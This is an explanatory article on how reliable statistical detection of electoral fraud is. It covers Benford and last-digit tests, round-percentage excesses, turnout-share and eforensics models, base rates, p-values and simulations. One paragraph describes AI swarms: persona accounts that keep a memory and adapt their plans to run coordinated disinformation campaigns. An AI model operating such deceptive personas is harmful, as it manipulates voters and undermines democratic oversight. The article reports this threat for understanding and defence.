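# How Reliable Is Automated Detection of Electoral Fraud and Manipulation?

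## What is being detected, and how errors are counted

Electoral fraud is illegal interference with an election, such as adding votes for one side, removing votes from another, or announcing results that do not match the ballots. Manipulation is broader and also covers conduct that many legal systems allow, such as running a network of fake accounts during a campaign. Observers, recounts and witnesses are still the usual ways to detect either. Over roughly the last two decades, researchers have added automated methods that search vote counts, voter records and online activity for patterns that honest behaviour would rarely produce. Election forensics applies these methods to reported results.

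Automated detection is appealing because software can check the results from every polling station, while observers can visit only a small share. In Turkey's June 2018 election, international observers assessed 121 of more than 150,000 polling stations, according to *Forensic analysis of Turkish elections in 2017–2018* (Klimek, Jiménez and colleagues, 2018). Cheating has also been common. *A Guide to Election Forensics* (Hicken and Mebane, 2017), written for the US government's aid agency, cites data on more than 170 countries from 1978 to 2004, in which 61% of countries had some known cheating and cheating marred a quarter of legislative elections. It adds that accurate methods would also help honest election officials by separating false accusations from real evidence.

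### Forms of fraud and the traces they leave

Ballot stuffing means putting ballots that no voter cast into the box. Each extra ballot raises both turnout and the favoured party's share, so on a chart of one against the other, polling stations with stuffed boxes trail off from the main cluster towards the corner where both are high. After Russia's State Duma election of September 2026, Khairutdinov (2026) used that trail in *About 60% of Paper Votes for United Russia Might be Fabricated* to estimate that some 18.4 million of the 30 million paper votes for United Russia, the ruling party, may be false. Some counts are also transcribed ballot by ballot. *Statistical study of the transcript of vote counts in multi-member constituencies* (2025) tests such transcripts for runs of identical ballots too long to have come from people voting one at a time, because ballots put into the box as a bundle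 can come out together.

Officials can also alter the tally without touching the ballots. If they move votes from one party to another, turnout does not change and no trail forms. Shukshin (2026), in *Here's How We Know Russia's Elections Were Fixed*, examined 73 changes in the published results for Moscow and found only votes switched between parties, with no stuffing. He set aside the turnout method for that reason. A discrepancy between a precinct's original tally sheet and its published result can reveal this kind of fraud. Meduza's *Election analyst Ivan Shukshin says Moscow precinct results are being rewritten* (2026) describes an original sheet from polling station 2700, which gave United Russia 21.5% of the vote and which a commission member had to "fight" to obtain. Without such a sheet, an outsider has little to compare the published figure with.

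Officials who invent results use too many round numbers and favor certain digits, as people generally do when they make up numbers. A single polling station reporting 70.01% for the ruling party is unremarkable, but a cluster of stations at 70.0% or 70.1%, with far fewer just below, suggests that somebody set a target. This example comes from *Identification of Electoral Irregularities by Statistical Methods* (Bochsler, Medzihorsky and colleagues, 2018), a report for the Venice Commission, the Council of Europe's advisory body on constitutional law.

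It is easier to predict what trace a type of fraud will leave than to identify the fraud from its trace. Ballot stuffing produces high turnout and a lopsided vote, but so does a local boss who orders people to the polls and tells them how to vote. Klimek and colleagues try to isolate coercion by comparing small polling stations with larger ones in the same district. They reason that small stations have fewer witnesses and make opponents easier to identify. They acknowledge that none of their tests offers incontrovertible proof.

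Ineligible and double voting hardly show in vote counts, since an ineligible voter's ballot looks like anyone else's. Signs of them appear in records about people, such as the same name and birth date on two lists, or a voter's change of address. Roll matching uses software to compare these records. Grimmer, in *In the voter fraud debate, be wary of junk science*, discusses a claim of this type, that thousands of people voted illegally in Georgia in 2020. Grimmer points out that officials who remove a voter from the roll give notice and a chance to restore the registration, whereas a researcher who finds a voter's name in a change-of-address database gives that voter no chance to correct the record.

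Coordinated online deception, in which operators run accounts that pose as unconnected citizens, leaves different traces. EUvsDisinfo, a project of the EU's diplomatic service, lists shared technical infrastructure, mirrored content and coordinated messaging among the signs. *Automated Disinformation and Malicious AI Swarms* (2026) distinguishes between simple botnets, synthetic personas that people still direct, and AI swarms, whose accounts keep a memory, hold a consistent character and adapt their plans. The components of such swarms already exist, but nobody has yet shown fully autonomous swarms in wide use.

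This field has two difficulties of its own. First, *Report on FIMI Threats* (2026), from the EU's diplomatic service (EEAS), defines foreign information manipulation and interference as "mostly non-illegal" behaviour, so there may be no offence to detect, and a method can then be judged only against a platform's rule or a researcher's definition. Second, the traces available for detection depend on who will share data. Polskie Radio (2026) reported that 88% of the about 43,000 items the EEAS analysed in 2025 passed through the social network X, and that the EEAS attributed this partly to easier access to X's data.

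Some forms of manipulation leave no trace in the vote counts. Bochsler and colleagues name unfair campaign conditions, irregular registration of candidates or voters, and practices such as wrongly invalidating ballots in the same way across a whole country, which leaves no honest region for comparison. Six weeks before the 2026 Duma vote, Russia's Supreme Court barred Yabloko, the only anti-war party. Statistical tests would find nothing wrong with an honest count of the votes for the remaining parties. Other fraud goes undetected because the authorities withhold data. Khairutdinov had to leave Moscow out of the estimate because about 80% of votes there were electronic and officials published them without a breakdown by polling station.

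Forgers who know the tests can fabricate results that pass them, so a clean test result never proves that an election was honest. Bochsler and colleagues cite one set of results whose digits matched the expected averages so closely that the analysts who found them suspected a deliberate signature.

### What a method can flag

An automated method flags one kind of item as suspicious: a whole election, a polling station, a voter or an online account. Error rates measured on one kind are a poor guide to error rates on another.

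Calling a whole election "fraudulent" may mean that the reported numbers are wrong or that the wrong candidate won. A little ballot stuffing in a landslide makes the numbers wrong without changing the winner. Hicken and Mebane's mixture model treats results as a blend of honest and fraudulent polling stations. It tests whether including fraud makes the model fit a district's results better, and it assigns each station a probability of fraud. The model can be right about the district but wrong about many of its stations. When the item being classified is a voter or an account, a mistake may harm a real person, so *How malicious AI swarms can threaten democracy* (2025) recommends that companies promptly disclose when they flag an account and have a process for handling false positives.

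An alert is a further step, a statement to officials or the public that fraud is likely. Meduza's *Proof that Russia's 2026 State Duma elections were the dirtiest parliamentary elections* (2026) uses "anomaly" for a statistical departure from expected voting and "falsification" for the crime. An alert can be wrong about the anomaly or about the fraud. In *No evidence for systematic voter fraud*, Eggers, Garro and Grimmer (2021) examined statistical claims about the 2020 US presidential election and found that each supposed anomaly was "either not a fact or not anomalous".

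In other cases, the pattern exists but its cause is uncertain. Walter Mebane estimated that Pennsylvania had more potentially fraudulent votes in 2024 than Donald Trump's margin of victory there, and noted that something other than intentional fraud could explain the finding. Votebeat's *Inside an academic model used to question Trump's win* (2026) reports that a campaign group, the Election Truth Alliance, then announced that an expert had found "vote manipulation concerns". The group's leaders acknowledge that statistics alone cannot prove fraud.

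### Counting the errors

Suppose a country has 10,000 polling stations and fraud took place at 100 of them. The base rate, the share of examined items that are fraudulent, is 1%. A method flags 90 of the 100 fraudulent stations, so its detection rate is 90%. It also flags 495 of the 9,900 honest stations, so its false positive rate is 5%.

| | Flagged | Not flagged | Total |
|---|---|---|---|
| Fraudulent stations | 90 | 10 | 100 |
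| Honest stations | 495 | 9,405 | 9,900 |
| All stations | 585 | 9,415 | 10,000 |

Precision is the share of flagged items that are in fact fraudulent. Here it is 90 out of 585, or about 15%. In general:

precision = (base rate × detection rate) ÷ [(base rate × detection rate) + (1 − base rate) × false positive rate]

The same method labels 9,495 of the 10,000 stations correctly, which is about 95% accuracy, but a method that never flagged anything would be 99% accurate. The flags are still useful, because a flagged station is about fifteen times as likely to be fraudulent as one picked at random. That is a good reason to send an auditor there, but not to announce that its officials cheated.

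A test's precision depends on the base rate, which varies with the unit being tested. Bochsler and colleagues report that since the 2000s critics have alleged large-scale fraud or manipulation in about three in ten elections worldwide. If that were the true rate, a test of whole elections with the same two error rates would have a precision of about 89%. If one registered voter in 10,000 were ineligible, a test of individual voters with those error rates would have a precision below 0.2%, meaning fewer than one flag in 500 would be correct.

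Filling in the table requires ground truth, meaning independent knowledge of whether fraud took place. Hand checks of paper ballots are a good source of it. *New research shows 2020 U.S. vote counts were extraordinarily accurate* (Dolan, 2025) describes a study of post-election audits in 856 US jurisdictions, which found an average counting error of thousandths of a percent. Such audits show that officials counted the ballots correctly, but not whether every voter was eligible. They also supply only honest cases, so an analyst can use them to estimate a false positive rate but not a detection rate, which requires elections with confirmed fraud.

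### P-values and multiple testing

Most forensic tests report a p-value. The analyst assumes that the election was honest and that honest results follow a statistical model, then computes the probability of data at least as unusual as the actual data. If the p-value falls below a threshold chosen beforehand, commonly 5%, the election fails the test. If the model is right, the threshold is the false positive rate.

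A p-value of 5% does not mean there is a 5% chance that the election was honest. In the table above, the method wrongly flags 5% of honest stations, yet 85% of the stations it flags are honest. If two elections show digits in the same proportions, the one with more polling stations is more likely to fail the test, so in a large country even a small, harmless departure from the model can look like strong evidence of fraud.

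Running many tests makes false alarms more likely. An honest election has a 95% chance of passing one test at the 5% level, but its chance of passing 20 independent tests is 0.95²⁰, or about 36%, so it has about a 64% chance of failing at least one. An analyst can easily accumulate 20 tests. The last digits of vote counts alone can be tested for whether they average 4.5, whether all ten digits occur equally often, and whether 0 and 5 appear too often, and Bochsler and colleagues list several more tests.

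The usual remedy is Bonferroni's inequality. The chance of at least one false alarm is at most the sum of the individual chances, whether or not the tests are independent, so setting each of the 20 tests at 0.25% keeps the overall chance to at most 5%. The stricter threshold also makes the tests miss more fraud. The correction does not work when an analyst notices a surplus of 0s and 5s and only then decides to test for it.

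Hicken and Mebane argue that the case for fraud grows stronger when several methods that respond to different features all indicate it. That is reasonable if the tests can give false alarms for different reasons. Bochsler and colleagues object that a single innocent cause, such as differences in tactical voting between districts, may trigger false alarms in many tests at once, and that some frauds show up in only one test, so the others cannot corroborate them.

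### The Venice Commission's 2018 report

The calculations so far assumed that the error rates were known. Daniel Bochsler, Juraj Medzihorsky, Carsten Schürmann and Philip Stark argue in the Venice Commission's report that nobody knows these rates for election forensics. The Commission took note of the report in March 2018.

With a reliable model of how honest results arise, a statistician could build a test with a guaranteed ceiling on false positives. Working out the detection rate would also require a reliable model of fraudulent results. Neither model exists, because political preferences do not follow laws like those of physics, against which the numbers could be checked. Analysts instead adopt working assumptions, for instance that a candidate's share does not depend on turnout. When results contradict the assumption, either something went wrong in the election or the assumption was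 false there, and the analyst cannot tell which from the p-value. A risk-limiting audit, which checks randomly drawn paper ballots, avoids this problem because the auditor controls the draw and so knows the probabilities.

In one of the report's examples, a polling centre has three stations. Candidate A wins two of them with 60.1% and 58.7%, and candidate B wins the third with 55%. If officials assigned voters to stations at random, the third result looks suspicious. If they assigned them alphabetically, a few large families who favour B may explain it. The vote counts are the same in both cases, so telling them apart requires knowing how officials assigned voters, which no results file records. The report also gives a larger-scale example. White Americans tend both to vote more and to lean Republican, which links turnout to party share without any fraud.

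The four experts conclude from this that an anomaly is never direct proof. Proof requires direct evidence, such as a rigorous audit against trustworthy paper records. Practitioners largely agree. Mebane says in the University of Michigan's *What Does a Crooked Election Look Like?* (2018) that "you can't tell why" a pattern looks unusual, since ordinary political strategy can produce many of the same patterns.

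The report also describes ways to help estimate these unknown error rates. Analysts can learn what honest results look like from comparable elections they have good reason to trust, instead of assuming a distribution. They can also run the same test on places with and without independently documented irregularities, as Bochsler and a colleague did for a referendum in which some municipalities had destroyed their ballots before a recount. If the test finds nothing where officials followed the rules, a finding elsewhere is more credible. However, an error rate measured in one country may not hold in another with different parties, districts and turnout habits.

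The experts do not advise giving up the methods. Foreign observers and members of the public often have no legal right to examine ballots, some voting machines produce no paper record, and paper records that suspects have handled may be worthless. In those places, the published numbers may be the only evidence an outsider can get. The report recommends reading them alongside observers' accounts and knowledge of the country.

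## Theory: statistical models of an honest count

Most election forensics tests measure how far the reported results depart from a model of an honest count. *Positive Empirical Models of Election Frauds* contrasts this "negative" approach with "positive" models, which describe the fraud as well. Both approaches require assumptions about honest voters, and these assumptions differ between families of tests.

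### Digit tests

Benford's law is the observation that in many kinds of data, numbers begin with low digits more often than with high ones. A town that grows by a steady percentage takes much longer to get from 10,000 to 20,000 inhabitants than from 80,000 to 90,000, so its population starts with a 1 in far more years than with an 8. The law also covers second digits, which it predicts to be less uneven. The probability that the second digit is d is

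P(d) = Σ log₁₀(1 + 1/(10k + d)), summed over the possible first digits k = 1 to 9.

This comes to about 12.0% zeros, 11.4% ones and so on down to 8.5% nines.

First digits are of little use for checking election counts, because polling stations are often similar in size. If every station in a city has between 600 and 900 voters and a candidate wins about half of them, nearly all of that candidate's counts will start with 3 or 4. Walter Mebane, a political scientist who developed much of this field, used second digits instead.

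Vote counts need not follow Benford's law, so the test requires an argument that honest counts do. In *Election Forensics*, Mebane (2006) assumes that voters arrive with firm intentions, that those intentions vary from precinct to precinct, and that a small share of votes are not cast or recorded as intended because of confusion, bad eyesight or faulty equipment. In simulations, this mixture often produced second digits close to Benford's frequencies. The argument does not extend to single voting machines, because the way voters are spread over machines can create its own pattern, which Mebane describes as "roughly equal division with leftovers" in an abstract reproduced in *Benford's Law and election outcomes* (2006).

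To run the test, the analyst counts how often each second digit occurs and computes the chi-square statistic:

X² = Σ (observed − expected)² ÷ expected, summed over the ten digits.

If the counts follow Benford's law, X² exceeds 16.9 only 5% of the time. Suppose a forger uses a computer to invent the results of 1,000 polling stations, with each second digit appearing exactly 100 times.

| Second digit | 0 | 1 | 2 | 3 | 4 | 5 | 6 | 7 | 8 | 9 |
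|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Expected | 120 | 114 | 109 | 104 | 100 | 97 | 93 | 90 | 88 | 85 |
| Observed | 100 | 100 | 100 | 100 | 100 | 100 | 100 | 100 | 100 | 100 |
| Contribution to X² | 3.33 | 1.72 | 0.74 | 0.15 | 0.00 | 0.09 | 0.53 | 1.11 | 1.64 | 2.65 |

The contributions add up to 12.0, so this wholly invented election passes the test. If the forger invents 2,000 stations in the same way, every contribution doubles, X² comes to 23.9 and the election fails. The differences between Benford's frequencies and even ones are small, so detecting them takes a lot of data.

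In Mebane's simulations, adding or removing votes in precincts where a candidate was already strong tended to trigger the test, but changing votes in a moderate number of randomly chosen precincts did not. In one scenario involving a candidate's strong precincts, changes of only 2% or 3% triggered it.

Honest counts can also fail the test. In Davis County, Utah, voters in 2004 could either tick a party's whole slate or choose a presidential candidate by name. Mebane tested the two kinds of vote for John Kerry separately and got a statistic of 8.1 for the slate votes and 17.0, just over the threshold, for the votes by name. The statistic for Kerry's combined total was 42.6, which Mebane attributed mostly to adding together two different kinds of vote.

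Testing each county separately also raises the chance of a false alarm. For Florida in 2000, Mebane ran 124 tests, one for each of two candidates in 62 counties. He corrected for the number of tests by limiting the false discovery rate, the expected proportion of false alarms among failed tests. This raised the threshold for failing a test from 16.9 to 30.2, and no county exceeded it. But Florida lost tens of thousands of votes that year to ballots with too many marks or none, so passing the tests did not mean that the count reflected what voters wanted.

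Deckert, Myagkov and Ordeshook (2011), in *Benford's Law and the Detection of Election Fraud*, challenge the assumption itself. In districts that elect a single member, voters tend to desert parties that cannot win (Duverger's law). Support then drops abruptly after the leading parties instead of tapering off, and they see good theoretical reasons why a free and fair election would not produce the smooth relationship that Benford's law needs. Mebane had written in 2006 that second-digit tests "show strong promise". His *Comment on "Benford's Law and the Detection of Election Fraud"* (2011) defends a more careful version but accepts that the expected frequencies must allow for ordinary strategic behaviour, and that the tests' usefulness for detecting fraud "remains an open question".

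Tests of the last digit require much weaker assumptions. If a party's counts range smoothly over several hundred votes, a count of 271 is about as likely as one of 278, so all ten last digits should be equally common. High digits are slightly more common where the distribution of counts rises and slightly less common where it falls, and these differences tend to cancel out. Beber and Scacco (2012), in *What the Numbers Say*, prove this for a broad class of distributions and use simulations to find the exceptions. Last digits are uneven when the counts barely vary (a standard deviation below about 10), when they cluster near a fixed maximum, or when many of them are very small. A fringe party that gets between zero and nine votes at most stations is likely to fail the test even in an honest election, because the last digit is then the whole count.

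In laboratory studies, people who invent numbers not only favour some digits but also avoid repeating a digit and tend to put neighbouring digits side by side. Beber and Scacco therefore look at the last two digits together. In honest counts, the two should match 10% of the time, be neighbours 20% of the time (counting 9 and 0 as neighbours), and be further apart the remaining 70%. Invented counts should have too many neighbouring pairs and too few matching or distant ones.

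This test could reveal only a narrow kind of fraud, in which officials make up totals in their heads at the tabulation stage. If they stuff 150 ballots into a box and then count the contents properly, the last digits stay evenly distributed. The test also misses totals that came from a random number generator. Tired counters who round a total to the nearest ten produce the same surplus of zeros as a forger, although rounding also breaks the rules. *Election Fraud* notes that all digit-based methods assume both that analysts know how digits behave in clean counts and that digits behave differently in fraudulent ones. For last digits, the first assumption is usually safe, but the second depends on how the forger produces the totals.

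### Excess round percentages

Officials who want to please their superiors may aim for a percentage instead of a count. Kobak, Shpilkin and Pshenichnikov (2014), in *Integer percentages as electoral falsification fingerprints*, looked for signs of this in seven Russian federal elections between 2000 and 2012. They counted the polling stations where turnout or the leader's vote share was within 0.05 percentage points of a whole number. The margin is necessary because a whole number of voters often can't produce an exact whole percentage. At a station with 974 registered voters, the closest possible turnout to 70% is 682 people, or 70.02%.

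That window covers a tenth of the distance between one whole percentage and the next, so turnout and the leader's share should each fall inside it by chance at about one station in ten. The probability that at least one of them does at a given station is 1 − 0.9² = 0.19, so about 17,100 of 90,000 stations should qualify.

This is only approximate, because at a station with exactly 100 voters every possible turnout is a whole percentage. Kobak and colleagues therefore simulated each election 10,000 times, keeping every station's actual size and treating its reported turnout and leader's share as the true leanings of its voters. Each simulated person voted independently, as if tossing a coin weighted to match. A reported 70.0% might come out as 68.7% in one run and 71.2% in the next, so any excess of round results would disappear. The number of round results in 2000 and 2003 was within the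 simulated range. From 2004 onwards it exceeded the number in all 10,000 simulations, by about 1,000 stations in most elections and nearly 2,000 in 2008.

Honest results also have spikes, which come from ratios of small whole numbers. At a station with 1,000 registered voters, a party can win exactly 75% of the vote at 250 different levels of turnout, because the number of votes only has to be divisible by four. It can win exactly 77% at only ten, because the number of votes has to be divisible by 100. In general, a share that reduces to a fraction with denominator m is possible at about 1,000/m levels of turnout. A chart of vote shares with very narrow bars will therefore have spikes at 1/2, 2/3, 3/4 and 3/5. Several of these are also round percentages, so anyone judging by eye may mistake them for signs of fraud.

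The remedy is to compare the spikes with those in simulated honest elections and to suspect only the ones that stand out. Kobak and colleagues simulated polling stations with the same whole-number arithmetic as the real ones, so innocent spikes appear in both sets of results. The Russian peaks also did not look like an arithmetical accident. They came at regular intervals of one and five percentage points, mostly above 70%, and there was none at 50%, where the effect of small fractions is strongest. Results also tended to fall just above a whole number, with a shortage just below it, as they would if officials were trying to reach a target.

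Other innocent explanations also fit the data poorly. Rounded counts are not the cause, because the excess shrank only slightly when Kobak and colleagues left out stations whose counts ended in zero. Russia's official tally sheets contain no percentages, so nobody could have rounded one while filling in the form. Families who vote together would scatter the results more widely and blur the peaks, and simulations with groups of up to ten like-minded voters produced no excess. The same analysis found nothing unusual in elections in Spain, Germany and Poland.

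It is hard to think of an honest electorate that prefers 75.0% to 74.6%, and few other forensic tests leave so little room for innocent causes. Even so, the paper's term for the indicator, "irrefutable", is too strong for any comparison with a model. The test also gives almost no idea of how much fraud there was. An official who aims for 80% may have added ten votes or a thousand, and one who aims for no particular figure leaves no peak. *A dual approach to proving electoral fraud using statistics and forensic evidence* (2024) uses tests for whole percentages to calculate the probability that an anomaly arose by chance, and the joint pattern of turnout and results to get a rough idea of the scale.

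### Turnout-share tests

A turnout-share test checks for the pattern that ballot stuffing leaves on a chart of turnout against the winner's share. In *It's not the voting that's democracy, it's the counting*, Klimek, Yegorov and colleagues (2012) built a model of this pattern with measurable quantities. The model requires only the number of eligible voters, valid votes and votes for the winner in each polling station or other local unit.

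Klimek and colleagues first model an honest count, in which most units cluster around a typical turnout and a typical vote share for the winner, with the scatter around those values following a bell curve. They estimate this scatter from the units below the peak, because ballot stuffing raises turnout and the winner's share and would inflate the scatter above the peak.

The model then adds two kinds of fraud. "Incremental" fraud takes place in a proportion f_i of units, where some of the non-voters and some of the opposition's votes go to the winner. "Extreme" fraud takes place in a proportion f_e, where nearly all of them do. If a unit has N eligible voters, true turnout a and true winner's share v, the winner's total after incremental fraud is

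N × [av + x(1 − a) + x^α(1 − v)a].

Here x is the intensity of the fraud, the fraction of non-voters for whom somebody casts a false ballot. The exponent α determines the fraction of opposition votes that are also switched to the winner, which is x^α. Take a station with 1,000 eligible voters, of whom 200 vote for the winner, 300 vote for others and 500 stay at home. If x is 0.2, officials add 100 false ballots for the winner. If α is 2, they also switch 0.2², or 4%, of the opposition's votes, which is 12. The station then reports a turnout of 60% and gives the winner 312 of 600 votes, or 52%, up from an honest 40%. If α is 0.5, they switch about 45% of the opposition's votes, and the winner gets 72%.

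Nobody observes f_i, f_e or α, so the researchers estimate them by simulating elections for every combination of values, moving f_i and f_e from 0 to 1 in steps of 0.01 and α from 0 to 5 in steps of 0.1. They keep the combination whose distribution of votes is closest to the real one, and average the results over 100 repetitions. For Russia's 2011 parliamentary election, the best fit had incremental fraud in 64% of units and extreme fraud in 3.3%. For Uganda's presidential election, the figures were 49% and 1.1%. The estimates of α suggest that stuffing predominated in Russia and vote switching in Uganda. Both proportions were zero for Switzerland and at or near zero for the other countries.

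Klimek and colleagues discuss two innocent causes of unusual vote distributions. Canada's results form two clusters because the winning Conservatives got 16.5% of the vote in Quebec and over 40% in most other provinces. Turnout was similar in both clusters, so the split did not register as fraud in the model. In Finland, where the True Finns party ran a radical campaign, the cluster spread in two directions, which they attribute to voter mobilisation. They concede that such differences may affect the estimate of incremental fraud, f_i, but maintain that they can "under no circumstances" explain extreme fraud.

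The difference between the two estimates is real. In 2011 about 3,000 Russian units, with more than two million eligible voters in total, gave United Russia 100% of the vote at close to 100% turnout. Kobak and colleagues explain that full turnout alone can have a clerical cause, because temporary polling stations at railway stations and airports report as many registered voters as ballots handed out. Unanimous votes in so many units are much harder to explain without fraud. The estimate of incremental fraud depends more on the decision to measure honest scatter below the peak. If a party has heartlands where it is exceptionally popular and turnout is high, honest units will spread further above the peak than below it, and the fitting procedure will attribute the excess to fraud.

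Sergey Shpilkin, a physicist who worked on the round-percentage study, has a simpler method. The analyst groups polling stations into bands by turnout and adds up the leader's votes and everyone else's in each band. The baseline is the ratio of the leader's votes to the others' in the main cluster, which the analyst takes to be honest. Multiplying the others' votes in each band by that ratio gives the leader's expected votes, and the method treats any votes above that number as anomalous. The example below takes the lowest band as the main cluster, where the leader has 0.8 votes for each vote cast for someone else.

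| Turnout | Votes for others | Leader's reported votes | Leader's expected votes | Anomalous votes |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 30–50% | 500,000 | 400,000 | 400,000 | 0 |
| 50–70% | 250,000 | 350,000 | 200,000 | 150,000 |
| Over 70% | 50,000 | 290,000 | 40,000 | 250,000 |
| Total | 800,000 | 1,040,000 | 640,000 | 400,000 |

Removing the 400,000 anomalous votes cuts the leader's share from 57% to 44%.

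The subtraction is correct if the main cluster is free of fraud, the leader's true support does not vary with turnout, and cheats only add votes. Switched votes in a high-turnout band are overcounted, because moving one vote from an opponent to the leader raises the leader's reported total by 1 and lowers the expected total by 0.8, which adds 1.8 anomalous votes. Switching votes in the main cluster has the opposite effect, because it raises the baseline and so hides fraud elsewhere.

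Suppose nobody cheated, and the high-turnout stations are in farming districts where the leader is popular and most people vote. The table would look the same, and the method would still flag 400,000 votes as anomalous. *His model was built to detect voter fraud* (Walker and Huseman, 2026) reports the same objection from Grimmer.

Analysts can reduce the problem by comparing similar places. In the lecture slides *Election Forensics*, Mebane (2024) plots Uganda's 2011 results as reported and again after removing the differences between provinces, and heads the second plot "Brittle Anomaly?". The adjustment removes only differences between provinces, so a contrast between town and village within one province remains.

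Agreement between tests is stronger evidence of fraud when the innocent explanations for their results differ. When Kobak and colleagues removed the 15 Russian regions with the strongest excess of whole-number percentages, the cluster of stations near 100% turnout and 100% support disappeared, and the link between turnout and the leader's share became much weaker. Strong local support for the leader might explain a link between turnout and vote share, but not why the same regions report so many whole-number percentages.

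### Mebane's eforensics model

Mebane's mixture model, eforensics, uses the scheme of Klimek and colleagues, and its estimation method also classifies each polling station. According to the National Press Foundation's *Eforensics Researcher Explains Procedural vs. Realized Fraud*, the model's only inputs are the numbers of eligible electors, registered voters, votes cast and votes for a particular candidate.

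Ferrari, McAlister and Mebane (2018), in *Developments in Positive Empirical Models of Election Frauds*, set out the equations. Each station belongs to one of three classes: no fraud, incremental fraud or extreme fraud. It has a true turnout t and a true leader's share v, neither of which anyone observes. Without fraud, and with everything expressed as a share of eligible voters,

abstentions = 1 − t
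leader's votes = tv.

With fraud,

abstentions = (1 − t)(1 − m)
leader's votes = tv + m(1 − t) + st(1 − v).

The quantity m is the fraction of non-voters who are counted as voting for the leader. Mebane calls these votes "manufactured". The quantity s is the fraction of opposition votes that are counted for the leader, or "stolen" votes. In the earlier example of 1,000 eligible voters, t is 0.5, v is 0.4, m is 0.2 and s is 0.04. Abstentions are then 40% of the electorate and the leader's votes are 31.2%, the same 312 votes as before. Both m and s are moderate in the incremental class and close to 1 in the extreme class.

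Two equations cannot determine four unknowns at a single station, so the model assumes that true turnout and true support follow a common distribution, which the analyst can allow to vary with known characteristics such as the county. A station close to what that distribution predicts probably belongs to the honest class, while one with too few abstentions and too many votes for the leader fits a fraud class better. The estimation is Bayesian. It starts with a prior, which describes what is plausible before seeing the data. A computer then draws many sets of values for the unknowns in proportion to how well they fit both the prior and the results.

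Some of these choices make the model more likely to find fraud. In one version of the 2018 model, the prior gives every possible mix of the three classes equal probability, so the average share of fraudulent stations under the prior is two thirds. With thousands of stations, the data should largely override this. In an earlier version, the estimated share of a fraud class could become small but never reach zero, and Ferrari and colleagues changed the method so that a class without support in the data could drop out. They also acknowledge that one variant, which treats voters at a station as independent, cannot account for results that vary more than independence allows. The model allows only one party to gain from fraud, so it cannot represent cheating by both sides.

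The output includes a probability of fraud for each station. A 90% probability of incremental fraud means that nine out of ten stations with similar numbers would belong to the incremental class, if every station belonged to one of the three classes and the assumed distributions were correct. It is not a 90% chance that somebody cheated, because a station with unusual numbers caused by a good canvassing operation or a hurricane still has to be assigned to one of the three classes.

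The margins of error also depend on the model being right. For Ohio's 2004 presidential election, Mebane estimates 177,874 "eforensics-fraudulent" votes, with an interval from about 166,000 to 187,000. This narrow interval reflects uncertainty about the model's unknown quantities, but not about the model itself.

The estimated share of incremental fraud was almost the same in Ohio (22.5%) as in Uganda's 2006 presidential election (22.8%). Yet an earlier study by Mebane and a colleague for the Democratic National Committee had found strong evidence against the claim that widespread fraud shifted votes from Kerry to Bush in Ohio. The estimated share of extreme fraud did differ, at 0.07% in Ohio and 2.6% in Uganda. As in the model of Klimek and colleagues, ordinary politics can more easily produce the patterns counted as incremental fraud than those counted as extreme fraud.

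In the equations, canvassing can have the same effect as ballot stuffing. In the example, 500 of the 1,000 eligible voters stay at home. Suppose the leader's campaign canvasses the neighbourhood and persuades 100 of them to vote for the leader. The station then reports 600 votes, 300 of them for the leader. It would have reported the same totals if officials had instead stuffed 100 ballots for the leader into the box. Canvassing that raised turnout equally everywhere would shift the common distribution, but campaigns concentrate on particular places, and the extra votes there look like manufactured votes.

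Strategic voting can look like stolen votes in the same way. If 12 supporters of a minor candidate vote for the leader to keep out someone they like less, the leader gains 12 votes, the opposition loses 12 and turnout does not change. Officials would produce the same result by counting 12 of the minor candidate's ballots for the leader. According to Ferrari and colleagues, fraud and strategic behaviour are hard to separate because both make voters' recorded choices more alike and both can create extra clusters in the results. They call this difficulty "fundamental" and say it may affect every method of election forensics.

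Mebane accepted, in writing to Walker and Huseman, that "nothing about the model per se" can distinguish fraud from strategic behaviour when both occur in the same election. He still uses the word "frauds", which he defines as malevolent distortions of voters' intentions that could change an outcome, even where nobody acted improperly. Michael Alvarez, who co-edited a book on election fraud, objects that "No one else thinks that's what the word fraud means". The objection is strong because readers will understand an estimate of fraudulent votes in the ordinary sense of the word. Mebane bases his case for the model on comparisons between its estimates and the decisions of courts and election authorities, which are evidence from outside the theory.

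### Misfit and cause

Statistical theory alone can show that results do not fit a model of an honest count, but not why. Some tests narrow the possible causes much further than others. Few explanations other than fraud fit an excess of results at exactly 75%, 80% and 85%, whereas a great many fit a failed second-digit test, including the design of the ballot paper. Positive models, which describe fraud explicitly, have the same limitation because their equations describe how the numbers change, and honest voters can change the numbers in the same ways.

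Even with data from a million polling stations, an analyst could measure the link between turnout and the leader's share very precisely and still not know whether canvassers or ballot-stuffers had produced it. For the station with 100 extra votes, an investigator would learn more from checking the list of people who signed for a ballot and asking those 100 people whether they remember voting.

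## Simulations and laboratory experiments

Researchers who create the fraud themselves know which results are false, so they can count both the false results a method misses and the genuine ones it flags. Some have simulated whole elections on a computer, others have altered real returns, and a team in Germany paid students to forge returns.

### Simulated fraud and the second-digit test

In *Benford's Law and the Detection of Election Fraud*, Deckert, Myagkov and Ordeshook simulated 136 two-candidate elections, each with 1,000 districts. Each simulated voter held a position on two policy issues and either abstained or chose the candidate whose position was closer. Turnout ranged from 40% to 60% across districts, and the winner's share ranged from 52% to 66% across elections. The researchers then rigged a copy of each election by moving between 0 and 30% of the loser's votes in each district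 to the winner. The average was 15%, enough to turn a 52–48 result into roughly 59–41.

They tested each candidate's counts separately. A set failed if its average second digit differed from the Benford's law average of 4.187 at the 1% significance level, so about one honest set in a hundred should have failed by chance.

| Simulated districts | Honest sets that failed | Rigged sets that failed |
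|---|---|---|
| All the same size | 80 of 102 (78%) | 72 of 102 (71%) |
| Varying in size | 57 of 170 (34%) | 68 of 170 (40%) |

When all districts had the same number of voters, honest counts failed the test more often than rigged ones. When district sizes varied, with small districts more common than large ones, the false positive rate fell to 34%, but the detection rate was only 40%. At those rates, a failed test multiplies the odds of fraud by about 1.2. The method in the earlier example, with a 90% detection rate and a 5% false positive rate, multiplies them by 18.

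Testing the two candidates' counts could also give opposite results. In one group of 15 rigged elections, the winner's counts failed 12 times and the loser's never failed, although all the stolen votes had come from the loser. The winner's counts had already failed in nine of those elections before the rigging.

Mebane argues in his published reply, *Comment on "Benford's Law and the Detection of Election Fraud"*, that the simulation's result was inevitable because its random components follow bell curves, and numbers drawn from a bell curve do not generally have the second digits that Benford's law predicts. He adds that nobody had shown the simulated digits to resemble those of any real election, and that no real precinct has 10,000 or 20,000 voters, as many of the simulated ones did. He had instead started with Florida returns whose second digits matched Benford's frequencies and looked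 for a mechanism that could reproduce them.

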